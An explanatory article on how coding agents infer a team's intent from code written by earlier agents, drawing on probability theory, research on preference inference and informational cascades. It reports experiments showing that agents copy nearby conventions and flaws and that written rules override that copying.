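# Coding agents that read earlier AI-written code as a sign of what people want

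## How a coding agent comes to rely on code written by earlier agents

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, reading, editing and testing code until it has finished a task. Developers use these agents for work such as fixing bugs and adding features. Their requests are usually short and leave out many details, and the agent fills in many of these from the project's existing code. Earlier agents wrote a growing share of that code. An agent can therefore find a choice that no person made, mistake it for something the people on the project want, and repeat it.

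Coding agents come to rely on earlier agents' code through the fairly ordinary process of accessing a project's files and adding their changes to the project.

### From a request to a merged change

A software project keeps its code in a repository. GitHub, a website where many projects store and discuss their code, compares a repository to a folder that holds all of a project's files and the history of each file. People add to that history by making commits. A commit is a saved change to one or more files, recorded with the account that made it, the time, and usually a short message about what changed.

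A developer commits unfinished work to a branch, a parallel version of the code, to keep it out of the version everyone shares. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the branch's changes into the shared code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, collaborators can then discuss the changes line by line while automated checks, such as tests, run on them. In a review, a collaborator comments on the proposal, either approving it or asking for further changes. Merging the pull request applies its changes to the shared code, where people and agents who work on the project later will find them. A project's administrators can require an approving review before merging, but they don't have to.

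A coding agent works on the same repository, but its model can only take in and produce text. The harness, the program around the model, does everything else. It gives the model tools, runs the commands the model produces and manages the text the model receives. *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" in this sense for Claude Code, the agent Anthropic builds around its Claude models. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

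*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step of the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first puts together a prompt containing general instructions to the model, a list of the available tools, any standing instructions from the user, a note of the agent's working folder and, at the end, the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as print a file. After a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop can run for hundreds of tool calls, and it stops when the model produces a message to the user and makes no more tool calls.

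If the request is for a new feature, the early tool calls mostly search the repository and open files that look relevant. Later ones edit files and run the project's tests, and any error messages go back into the prompt so that the model can try again. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) explains that searching matters because a software project contains a lot of text and a model has a limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. During a task, the files that the search happened to find are therefore most of the model's information about how that project does things.

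Some agents stop when the code is finished and leave the changed files on the developer's machine. Others commit the changes or open a pull request. For example, a developer on GitHub can assign an issue (a written suggestion or task) to GitHub's agent, Copilot. Copilot explores the code, edits it and runs tests in a temporary environment, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. It then opens a pull request, and GitHub notifies the developer that Copilot has requested a review.

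The model receives instruction files without having to search for them. These files, usually with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, hold standing guidance for agents, such as which commands run the tests, what style to write in, and how the team works. Claude reads CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends the file for context that the model could not infer from the code. Codex gathers the AGENTS.md files from the top folder of the repository down to the folder it is working in. It then places their text before the user's request, in messages with the same "user" role, as OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* explains.

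Ordinary source files reach the model differently, as tool output. When the model asks for a file, the harness returns its text, which includes no record of who wrote it or why unless someone added one in a comment.

A coding agent usually can't see the conversation in which an earlier agent did its work. Anthropic notes that each new Claude Code session starts without the conversation history of previous ones. Claude Code saves a transcript on the developer's machine, and Claude can store notes that load in later sessions, but an agent that another developer starts months later will usually have little besides the repository. That agent can see what an earlier agent wrote but has to guess at any reason for writing it that way.

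### Why an agent settles open details from existing code

Suppose a developer asks for a page where customers can see their invoices. The request doesn't specify the names of the new functions, the format of the dates, the order of the invoices or what the customer should see if the database fails to respond. Hardly anyone would write all this down, and often the developer has no view on it, but writing the code still requires a choice in each case.

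When a task doesn't specify how to implement something, an agent can ask, look at how the project has handled something similar, or use its default, which is the implementation it produces when neither the task nor relevant existing code points to one.

Companies that build coding agents discourage them from asking about small details. OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex tells the model to fill in missing details with reasonable assumptions and to ask questions only when it cannot continue. OpenAI's guide for a newer model, *Using GPT-6.2*, suggests similar wording and adds that the agent should make reversible assumptions and state them. Most users presumably prefer this, because agents often run in the background while the developer does something else, and one that stopped to ask about every function name would save little time.

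By contrast, the same companies repeatedly recommend looking at existing code. The prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex instructs the model to follow the codebase's patterns, helper functions and naming, and to search for earlier solutions before writing new logic. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggests that the agent reuse existing classes, methods and data representations as long as the result stays correct. Google went further in the instructions it gave its command-line agent in June 2025, telling the model to mimic the style, structure and architectural patterns of the surrounding code. The programmer Simon Willison, posting as simonw, copied out those instructions in *System prompt for Gemini CLI*.

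Anthropic gives similar advice to the people who write the requests. It warns that "Claude can infer intent, but it can't read your mind," and one remedy it suggests is pointing the agent to example patterns in the project. It also provides a prompt template for asking the agent to study how an existing feature works, then build a new one the same way.

All of this is advice and suggested wording, which developers can change or ignore. It shows what the companies want agents to do, but not how reliably agents do it.

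The advice to follow existing conventions seems sound for most code. A program that handles errors the same way throughout is easier to read and fix, and other programs may depend on a format that an agent would otherwise vary. A new employee would do much the same in the first week, but would also learn things that are not in the files, such as what the team is trying to achieve, which shortcuts it tolerates for business reasons, and what people complained about in last month's meeting. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* makes this comparison and concludes that an agent has no organisational memory and does not know "which convention is load-bearing and which is just habit".

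The Codex prompt tells the model to conform to existing conventions and, "if you must diverge, state why", but does not require it to explain why it conforms. GPT-6.2's suggested prompt asks the model to state its assumptions, which might help. But an agent that treats an existing format as the project's convention may not consider its choice an assumption, and so may not state it. With either prompt, a person is more likely to notice when an agent departs from existing code than when the agent copies it.

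### An example: the bare list and the wrapped list

In an invented, routine example, a small company runs a web service, a program that answers requests from other programs over the internet. The company's phone app requests a user's details, for example, and the service returns them as JSON, a plain-text data format. A developer asks a coding agent, in one line, to add a way for the app to fetch a user's tasks.

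There are two common ways to send back a list. The service can return it bare:

```
[{"id": 1, "title": "Send invoice"}, {"id": 2, "title": "Book room"}]
```

Or it can wrap the list in an object, with the list itself in a field called "data":

```
{"data": [{"id": 1, "title": "Send invoice"}, {"id": 2, "title": "Book room"}]}
```

Both forms work. The bare list is shorter, and the app can use it directly. The wrapped form lets the team later add a total count or a link to the next page of results without breaking older versions of the app. Adding these to a bare list would mean switching to the wrapped form, which would break any program that expects the bare one. A team could reasonably choose either, but it would probably want to make that choice deliberately.

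The request does not specify whether the list should be returned bare or wrapped in an object. The agent searches the repository and finds code that returns a single user or a single invoice, but nothing that returns a list. No instruction file covers the point either, so the agent returns a bare list, which is its default. The tests pass because none of them checks the outer shape of a response. The agent then opens a pull request that touches five files. The reviewer carefully checks whether one user could fetch another user's tasks, finds no problem there, and approves and merges the change without noticing that the service now returns a bare list, which nobody had asked for.

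Seven months later, another developer asks for a way to fetch a user's projects. A new agent takes the job with no access to the earlier conversation. It searches for code that returns a list, finds and reads the tasks file, and writes code that returns the projects as a bare list too. Its closing message correctly reports that the new code follows the service's existing pattern for lists.

### What the second agent has learned

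The second agent has learned from the code that the service has one list and that the list is bare. The phone app can presumably handle that format. This is a decent reason to send the projects in the same format, even if nobody at the company cares which one is used, because one format is less work for the app than two.

What it has learned about the team's wishes is harder to pin down. The tasks file is now a precedent, an implementation choice already in the repository that a later author may copy, and several different pasts could have put it there:

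- The team discussed the question, chose bare lists, and the first developer told the agent so.
- The developer left the question open, and the reviewer saw the bare list and liked it.
- The reviewer saw it, would rather have had the wrapper, and let it go because it was late on a Friday.
- It never crossed anyone's mind.

The last of these is what happened, but the file could read the same after any of them. The second agent could also check the commit history, where it would find a date and the first developer's account, possibly with a line crediting an agent as co-author. (Developers can switch such lines off, as Robbes and colleagues point out.) But that developer never chose the format, and the history would not show what the reviewer noticed or missed.

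The example runs together three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

How much the tasks file shows about what the team wants depends on how files like it usually come about, and on whether a team that wanted something else would have changed it by now. A careful human newcomer would have to weigh the same evidence.

An agent that reads such a file might copy its format because it takes the format for the team's preference. It might also copy the format for consistency, whatever the team prefers, or because a model that has just read one piece of code tends to continue in the same manner. The projects file would look the same in each case. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents copy what they find, and whether they also copy it when it is bad, because the companies' prompts can't show this.

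Once the second agent's change merges, the repository has two bare lists. A third agent, asked for a list of customers, finds both. Two files that agree look more like a rule than one does, and five would look even more like one. But the team's wishes influenced neither file, because the first agent wrote the bare list by default and the second copied it. If the first agent had written the wrapper instead, the third might have found two wrapped lists and had just as much reason to conclude that the team wanted those.

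## When existing code is evidence of what people want

The agent that added the projects feature had one bare list as evidence of what the team wanted. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding a file like this if the team wants bare lists, divided by the probability of finding it if the team wants wrapped lists.

Code is evidence of intent (what the people responsible for the project want, whether or not they have said it) when this ratio differs from 1. A ratio above 1 favours bare lists, and a ratio below 1 favours wrapped ones. At 1, the file is equally likely whichever format the team wanted, so reading it should not make an agent any surer of what they want.

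Philosophers of science call this the law of likelihood, which *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) credits to Ian Hacking. Hacking later doubted that a given ratio stands for the same strength of evidence in every application. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* points out that people in many sciences agree on the likelihoods. A more basic difficulty with code is that there are no agreed figures for how often teams that want wrapped lists end up with bare ones, so the figures below are invented. They show which facts about a file's history change the answer, and roughly by how much.

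### The bare list, with numbers

Suppose an agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the team wants bare lists, which is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after reading the file.

If a human colleague wrote the tasks file by hand, they probably knew something about the team's habits. Suppose such an author writes a bare list 90% of the time when the team wants bare lists, and 20% of the time when it wants wrapped ones. A bare list in the file then multiplies the odds that the team wants bare lists by 90/20, or 4.5. Even odds become 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%.

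An agent that has no instructions on the point and always writes bare lists would have produced the same file for either team, so both probabilities are 100%, their ratio is 1, and the answer stays at 50%. The agent's file and the human's might differ only in provenance, the record of who or what wrote the code and on whose instruction. Unlike the agent, the human author had some way of knowing what the team wanted.

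The team has also had seven months in which to object. Suppose 30% of teams that wanted wrapped lists would have said so, in the request or after seeing the result, and someone would then have changed the code. The agent's bare list would survive in the other 70% and in every team that wanted bare lists. The resulting likelihood ratio of about 1.43 raises the probability that the team wants bare lists from 50% to 59%.

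| How the bare list came about | Probability of finding it if the team wants bare lists | Probability of finding it if the team wants wrapped lists | Resulting probability that the team wants bare lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A human colleague wrote it | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| An uninstructed agent wrote it | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Either of them wrote it, with equal probability | 95% | 60% | 61% |
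| An uninstructed agent wrote it and nobody objected | 100% | 70% | 59% |
| Agents made ten copies, and the reader wrongly counts ten separate silences | 100% | 3% | 97% |

The result for silence depends heavily on the 30% probability that a team that wanted wrapped lists would have spoken up. If that probability were 90%, the team's silence would give 91%, which is more than the human author's file gave. So AI-written code can be good evidence of intent if people who cared about the choice had a real chance to notice it. A review only helps to the extent that the reviewer looked at that choice.

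The last row shows a mistake an agent could easily make. Later agents copy the file until the repository holds ten bare lists. An agent that treats each copy as a fresh chance for the team to object multiplies the odds by 1.43 ten times and arrives at 97%. (If it took the copies for the independent work of ten human colleagues, it would get odds of over three million to one.) But the copies exist only because the original does, and a reviewer who overlooked the format the first time will probably overlook it the tenth time, when it looks normal. If one oversight explains why nobody objected to any of the ten, the right answer is still 59%. A higher probability would be justified if ten reviewers had each considered the format afresh.

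A departure from an agent's default can be strong evidence of a human decision, even when the default itself is almost no evidence of one. If uninstructed agents always write bare lists, a wrapped list in an agent's file means somebody asked for it or the agent copied it from somewhere. Agents' defaults appear to be very uniform on some choices. In *Precedent or Intent* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four agents with no relevant code to copy made the same choices in 359 of 360 runs and never wrapped a response.

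All of these figures apply only to teams that want one format or the other. Many teams will have no preference, so their files can't be evidence of one.

### Inferring preferences from a room that someone has lived in

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a paper on household robots, treats the same inference more optimistically. It starts from the observation that people have usually been living in a place before a robot arrives, and have already arranged it more or less as they like it.

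In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for a while and would probably have broken the vase by now if she had paid it no attention. Because the vase is intact, the robot infers that she cares about vases and goes around it. The robot learns very little about whether she likes the carpets, because they would look the same whether or not she did.

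The likelihood ratio applies here too. If a careless Alice would have broken the vase 80% of the time (another invented figure), an intact vase is five times as likely with a careful Alice as with a careless one.

Their algorithm does this for a whole room at once. It represents what Alice wants as a set of weights, θ, on features such as the number of broken vases or whether she is standing on a carpet. For any given θ, it predicts how she would move, assuming that she nearly always picks an action that is much better for her and picks almost at random between actions that are about equally good. It then adds up the probability of every past that could have led to the room as the robot finds it:

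p(room now | θ) = sum of p(past | θ) over all pasts that end in this room

The algorithm searches for weights that make this probability high, while a prior keeps them from becoming extreme. The robot then acts on a mixture of the inferred weights and its explicit instructions. In tests in small simulated rooms, it avoided the vase. It also inferred that Alice wanted apples picked because there were two in a basket, although nobody had given it a task.

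The method failed in a room where the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. She would have left the vase alone whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact and broke it on the way to its own goal. Many details in a codebase are like this vase. A reviewer checking whether users could see each other's tasks had no particular reason to look at the format of the list, so its survival is weak evidence of what the reviewer thought of it.

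The researchers also varied how long the robot assumed Alice had been acting. A longer period made the intact vase stronger evidence that she cared about it. But gathering only two apples in a hundred steps suggested that she didn't want apples very much. Similarly, a file's survival for seven months is stronger evidence of what people want if the team kept working on the service and had reasons to look at its lists than if nobody opened the file.

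All of this assumes that Alice arranged the room. To separate her effects from everything else, the algorithm must be given a model of how the world changes without her. One test room contains a toy train that moves along its track by itself, and the algorithm correctly infers nothing about where Alice wants the train. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later replaced much of this hand-built knowledge with learned models and recovered a specific skill from one snapshot of a simulated body, but the snapshot was still taken while the body was performing that skill.

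Shah and colleagues noted that their method would miss people's preferences for things that human effort didn't produce, such as the oxygen in the air. A repository full of agents' work has the opposite problem, because it contains arrangements that no human preference produced. A coding agent that applied the same reasoning there would mistake other agents' choices for evidence of what people want.

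### Mistaking an action for an observation

The error is easiest to see when the same model makes the choice and draws conclusions from it. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed this case for sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it. Language models are sequence models that predict pieces of text.

The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns by watching to predict what happens. If the model is only a spectator and the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there.

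Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. The correct probability that the prize is in box 1 is still one half. But if the model processes its own pick in the same way as the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to box 1 before the box is opened. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that one.

The paper describes the mistake in the language of causal inference. An observed action came about in the usual way, so it carries information about its causes, here the expert's knowledge of where the prize was. An intervention sets the action from outside and cuts the link to those causes. Researchers write an intervention as do(a), and in the example:

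P(prize in box 1 | the expert opened box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

After an intervention, the model can still learn from the effects of its action, such as finding a frog when it opens the box, but it cannot learn anything about the prize from having chosen the box.

A longer example shows how the mistake can persist despite contrary evidence. A gambler repeatedly chooses one of five arms on a machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert chooses the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates this expert and treats its own choices as the expert's will count each pull of arm 3 as six-to-one evidence that arm 3 is better than arm 1. If the pull pays nothing, that is three-to-one evidence against arm 3, which still leaves odds of two to one in its favour. The model therefore grows more confident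 in arm 3 even when the arm pays nothing. In one of the paper's sample runs, the model pulled arm 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. In the three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more arms early on and pulled arm 1 most often towards the end.

The two agents in the invented company differ slightly from this case because they ran in separate sessions, possibly on different models, so the later agent really did observe the tasks file. But it makes the gambler's mistake if it assumes the file's author knew what the team wanted. It should instead use the probabilities for an author who did not know. These are the same whatever the team wants, so they cancel, and the answer is 50%, just as if the agent had written the file itself. Ortega and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which a language model's output ends up in a body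 of web text. A model that learned from that text again would only confirm its own biases.

They also say that treating an action as an observation does little damage if the other evidence already reveals the hidden fact. If a user asks for wrapped lists, for example, the agent doesn't need to infer that preference from old files. The danger is therefore greatest for the small details that people leave out of their requests.

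Language models can also be trained not to make this mistake. In the method the paper describes, an expert shows what it would have done at each point where the model acted. The theory therefore can't establish how often current coding agents make the mistake. Measuring that requires experiments on the agents themselves.

### When followers' choices stop carrying information

Once several agents have copied a choice, the repository holds a sequence of decisions, each made by an agent that could see the earlier ones. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents an economic model of such sequences. In the model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private piece of evidence about its value and can see what earlier people did, but not their evidence.

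Suppose farmers are deciding whether to plant a new seed. The seed has a 50% chance of being worth planting, and each farmer has run a small trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time.

1. The first farmer's trial goes well, so she plants.
2. The second farmer's trial goes badly. He infers that hers went well, the two results cancel out, and he tosses a coin. It comes up in favour of planting.
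3. The third farmer's trial goes badly too. But she has seen two people plant, and even allowing for a possible coin toss, that makes it 75% likely that the seed is good. Her own result brings this down to 57%, so she plants anyway.
4. The fourth farmer knows that the third would have planted whatever her trial showed. Her choice is no use to him as evidence, which leaves him in the same position that she was in.

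Everyone after that plants as well. Even if a thousand of these farmers had trials that went badly, their fields would not show it. The paper calls this an informational cascade. If each trial is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula implies that about a quarter of such sequences end with everyone making the wrong choice, although every farmer has reasoned correctly.

A cascade is also fragile. The thousandth farmer knows that the crowd is following only one or two trials. A single published result, even one slightly less reliable than a private trial, is therefore enough to make farmers use their own evidence again. If they could see each other's results as well as each other's fields, a long enough run of bad trials would end the cascade even without a published result.

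The case of the bare lists is worse than that of the farmers' fields in two ways. The first farmer had evidence about the seed, but the first agent had none about what the team wanted, so later agents copied a choice that carried no information about it. The farmers also account correctly for imitation, so the thousandth still puts the seed at 75%. An agent that counts each file as a separate vote becomes more confident with every copy, and it would need far more than one comment from the team to change its estimate.

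### What can bind an agent when nobody chose the format

Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguished cascades from conventions, which also lead people to do the same thing. For example, drivers keep to one side of the road because everyone else does. They don't need to believe that the left is better than the right, and the convention gets stronger with every driver who follows it.

Code has many arrangements of this kind, so weak evidence of intent is not by itself enough reason for an agent to depart from the existing code. The most pressing reason to follow it is compatibility. The phone app already reads the tasks as a bare list, so wrapping them would break the app, even though nobody wanted that format. Nothing reads the projects list until the new feature ships, so compatibility doesn't yet decide its format.

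Consistency is the better argument for giving the projects list the existing format, because the app then doesn't have to handle a second one. This argument gets stronger as agents make more copies, while the evidence of intent does not. With ten bare lists in the service, an eleventh list in another format would be a nuisance, even if the ten are weak evidence of what anyone wants.

A requirement is something the code has to satisfy, such as a promise to a business partner that the software will return bare lists. The file may not show that such a requirement exists. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a chain of if-else conditions where a lookup table would also have worked. A developer may have written the chain to meet an earlier requirement or out of personal preference, and an agent that has only the code cannot tell which.

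One way to separate these reasons is to imagine the lead developer saying, "I'd rather we wrapped our lists." The argument from intent would no longer apply. But the app would still break if the tasks list changed before the app did, and the promise to the partner would still hold. Consistency would affect only when to make the change, since the team could wrap all its lists together or put up with two formats for a while.

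The later agent therefore gave a reasonable basis for its choice when it cited the service's existing pattern in its closing message. It would have had almost no evidence for saying that the team prefers bare lists.

### Chesterton's fence when a machine built the fence

Programmers have a traditional rule, named after a fence in an example by the writer G. K. Chesterton, that they should not remove code until they know why it is there. *Chesterton's Fence is no more* (2025), a software engineer's blog post, explains that the rule assumes colleagues are sensible, so a line that looks odd probably solved a real problem.

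The engineer then came across code that read a single value from a database. If the connection failed, the code retried, making up to five attempts in all and doubling the wait after each failure. A language model had written it and had overcomplicated a simple call. In the past, code like this would have suggested that someone had added the retries because of an earlier outage.

The rule is weaker here for the same reason that the bare list was. Retry code takes a person time to write, so people seldom add it unless something has gone wrong. A model can easily add the same fifteen lines whether or not anything ever failed, so finding them in its code is much weaker evidence that they were added for a reason.

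*Chesterton's Fence is no more* concludes that developers should assume any behaviour without a test is unnecessary and safe to remove. This goes too far, because a likelihood ratio near 1 means only that the code is poor evidence of a reason, not that there was no reason. And even if nobody had a reason for writing the code, something may depend on it now. The database connection might have become unreliable since the retries were added, with the retries hiding the problem from users. The phone app also depends on the outer shape of the bare list, which has no test either.

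Agents may be more prone to the opposite mistake. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, an undated post on the blog Perhaps worth considering, complains that agents assume all existing code is there for a reason. For instance, they add a fallback to protect a feature that the developer wrote yesterday and is now trying to replace. The next agent protects the fallback too, and the project fills up with restrictions that nobody needs. The post is one developer's impression, without any counts, but the behavior it describes is what would happen if agents read every file as the work of a well-informed colleague.

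Developers usually find out who wrote a line of code with git blame, a command that lists the account behind the latest change to each line. Voss argues on a personal blog that, for AI-written code, the command identifies only the person who accepted the line. It is still worth asking that person why the line is there, but they may remember only that the agent wrote it and the tests passed.

When nobody can say why the code is there, an agent can look for what depends on it by searching for code that uses it, or by removing it on a branch and running the tests. These checks can miss dependencies. The phone app may well live in a separate repository. A search of the service's files would then find nothing that reads the tasks list, and an agent that relied on that search and changed the format would break the app.

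## How strongly agents follow the code they find

Zhu and colleagues ran 5,625 trials to test whether agents use their defaults or copy existing code when a request leaves a detail open, and whether written instructions change that choice. Agents usually copied the existing code closest to the new feature if that code was consistent, even when it conflicted with their defaults. When a written rule called for something different, they nearly always followed the rule instead.

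### The experiment

The researchers built a small task-management service, much like the one in the invented example. Three of its files create, update and list tasks, and three more do the same for projects. In each trial, an agent adds a way to fetch a single task. The request leaves one detail open, such as whether to wrap the response in a "data" field. Hidden tests accept either option, and the researchers record which one the agent chose.

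The study covers six details of this kind and four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol running in Codex. Each combination of agent and set-up ran 15 times, every time in a fresh copy of the repository. There were three stages:

1. The researchers deleted all six files, so that the agent had no similar code to copy. This showed its defaults.
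2. They restored the files and varied how many of them, and which ones, used each option.
3. They made all six files use one option, then told or showed the agent that they wanted the other.

### What agents do with nothing to copy

With the six files gone, the agents agreed on every detail.

| Detail left open | The agents' default | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to send a task's ID | As a number: `1` | As text: `"1"` |
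| How to write field names | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| How to return the task | Bare | Wrapped in "data" |
| What to call a yes-or-no field | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| What to do if the task doesn't exist | Return an error on the spot | Pass the error to a central handler |
| How to find the label for a priority | Lookup table | Chain of if-else conditions |

The agents used these defaults in all but one of 360 runs, in which Sonnet 4.6 didn't use a lookup table. Zhu and colleagues point out that each default is the most direct way to write the code, while the other option adds something the task gives no reason for, such as a conversion or a wrapper.

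Models share defaults on larger choices too. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks and asked them to use an external library (ready-made code that a program can import), but didn't specify which. All eight used the same three libraries most, and none used more than 39 different libraries. One of the three, the numerical library NumPy, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it.

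The same researchers asked the models to start five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to respond very quickly. The models still used Python most often in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. When asked to rank languages for these projects, they put the language they mostly used first in only 7 of the 40 cases. A model's default language can therefore be poor evidence of what the model would recommend, let alone of what a team wants.

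These were older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, answering single prompts without a repository. Agents working in real projects, by contrast, used a surprisingly diverse set of libraries across the 26,760 pull requests that Twist and Zhang (2025) examined in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new dependency (outside code that the project needs to run). The variety may have come from the projects, with agents mostly using the libraries each one already had.

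### How much existing code it takes

In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues put the six files back and told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, without saying what they were. When all six files used the option that agents don't choose by default, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 runs. For example, agents used a lookup table in 59 of 60 runs when they had nothing to copy, but in none of 60 runs when every file had a chain of if-else conditions.

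Real repositories are often less consistent, so the researchers also mixed the two options. They left the three project files alone and changed the task files one at a time:

| Task files changed to the other option | Runs in which the agent used that option | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 3 | 0 of 360 | 0% |
| 1 of 3 | 74 of 359 | 21% |
| 2 of 3 | 175 of 360 | 49% |
| 3 of 3 | 347 of 360 | 96% |

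(For five of the six details, the changed files used the option that agents avoid by default. For priority labels, they used the default.)

The effect varied widely from one detail to another, which the averages don't show. With only one file changed, Sonnet 4.6 sent IDs as text in 10 of 15 runs. But no agent used the name `is_completed` in more than 1 of 15 runs until all three task files had names of that form.

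Agents copied the wrapper less reliably than anything else. When all three task files wrapped their responses, the two GPT agents always did the same, but Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 8 of 15 runs and Opus 4.8 in 9. The invented company's first agent happened to write a bare list, so a later agent that also writes one is following both the precedent and its own default. If the first agent had written a wrapped list, the next one might have copied it less reliably.

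### Which files agents copy

The project files had much less influence. When the three project files used one option and the three task files used the other, agents followed the project files in 13 of 360 runs. In the last row of the table, three files also used the changed option, but agents adopted it in 347 of 360 runs. An agent that only counted files would have treated these two repositories the same way.

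In the 45 trials where Sonnet 4.6 had access to project files with text IDs, those files always appeared in its context, and it discussed their conflict with the task files in 22 of those trials. It still used the task files' format. The project files did help when they agreed with the task files. When both groups of files wrapped responses, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 wrapped theirs in every run.

The effect also depended on which task file held the example. When only the file that lists tasks used names like `projectId`, Sonnet 4.6 copied that style in 11 of 15 runs. When only the files that create and update tasks used it, Sonnet never did. GPT-6 Sol used text IDs in none of 15 runs with two examples, but in all 15 when the researchers moved one of those examples into the listing file. Placement had no clear effect on Opus 4.8's IDs.

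The study doesn't explain why the listing file had so much influence. The agents may have used it as a template because listing tasks is the job most like fetching one, since both read tasks without changing them. That would differ from working out what the team wants, because a preference held across the whole team should also show up in the project files.

### Written rules and code examples

Agents follow existing code much less when someone says they want something different. In the third stage, Zhu and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol on IDs and on the wrapper, with all six files using the opposite of the option the researchers wanted. They counted a run as a success if the new code passed the tests and used the wanted option.

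| What the request added | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 of 60 |
| A short code example of the wanted option | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule that the option takes priority over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| Both the rule and the example | 60 of 60 |

When given only the example, Sonnet 4.6 was the only agent that failed, and it ignored the example in every run on IDs. This is odd because a single file in the repository had swayed Sonnet most often on IDs. The example shows a format but leaves unclear whether it should override the six files that do otherwise, and the two agents seem to have resolved this differently. The rule is unambiguous on this point. In a separate set of trials, it worked in all 60 trials when it was in the request and in all 60 when it was in an instruction file.

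So a team that knows what it wants can get it by writing a sentence or two. This would not have helped the invented company, because nobody there had thought about the format of lists.

### Results in open-source projects

The researchers repeated parts of the experiment in four open-source web services written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They rewrote the existing code that handled the same kind of data as the new feature and, where possible, similar code for another kind of data. The requests included no guidance about the choice.

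Of 960 runs, 948 passed the tests, and the researchers could classify the error-handling choice in 945 of those. In all 945, the agents followed the code for the same kind of data. Changing only the code for the other kind of data made no difference.

Results for the wrapper were more mixed. Agents matched the closest code in 355 of 417 successful runs (85%), but this overstates how much they copied. In 207 of the 417, the closest code returned bare responses, which agents also did by default in the first stage, so they might have done it anyway. When the closest code used the wrapper, agents used it in 148 of 210 runs (70%). GPT-6 Sol copied the wrapper most of the time in all four projects. Sonnet 4.6 always copied it in two projects, copied it in 9 of 30 runs in another, and never copied it in the Go project.

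An instruction file also worked in these projects. When the existing code returned bare responses, a file that asked for the wrapper raised the number of successful runs from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

In the open-source projects, the agents copied without being told to, which suggests that the copying in the second stage wasn't only due to the researchers' instruction to follow conventions. But even when a request includes no guidance, the model still receives the harness's own instructions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) extracted these instructions from several widely used agents and found that they cover how the model modifies code, among other things. Users usually can't see all of them, and they can change between releases. The open-source results therefore describe a model and its harness together.

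Other limits are harder to address. The findings on the number and placement of files come only from the small test service, which has one type of task. The open-source trials covered only two of the six details. The task files differed from the project files in both subject and location, so the study can't show which difference made agents prefer them.

### Copying flaws

Both options worked in all of these trials, so copying did no harm. But existing code can be wrong, and researchers noticed early on that language models tend to continue mistakes.

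In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model that long predates the current agent of the same name. They compared the code it wrote after correct examples with the code it wrote after examples containing subtle bugs, such as a single mistyped character. It made more mistakes after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Because the model did better after correct examples, the researchers concluded that it could write better code but was matching its prompt instead. They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had simply confused the model, since its training data contained plenty of poor code.

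That model had learned to predict how a piece of code would continue, so its training more or less rewarded matching the prompt. Later tools have been trained far more to be useful, but they still reproduce flaws from the code they read. *Comment Traps* (2025) tested GitHub Copilot and the editor Cursor on files that contained defective commented-out code, which is code that a developer has disabled but not deleted. Disabling code suggests, if anything, that someone no longer wanted it to run. Even so, its presence led both tools to produce more defective code, and telling them to ignore the disabled code reduced the defects by at most 21.84%.

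*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence on current agents. The researchers removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a known bug had once let a program misuse its memory, then asked an agent to write the code again from a short description. Each task had two versions, with similar code elsewhere in the project more secure in one than in the other. The researchers then ran the finished program on an input known to trigger the original bug.

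All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code nearby was insecure. The difference ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working, secure code in 91% of runs when the nearby code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure. In one example, it included a check against reading past the end of the program's data only when a neighbouring file had that check.

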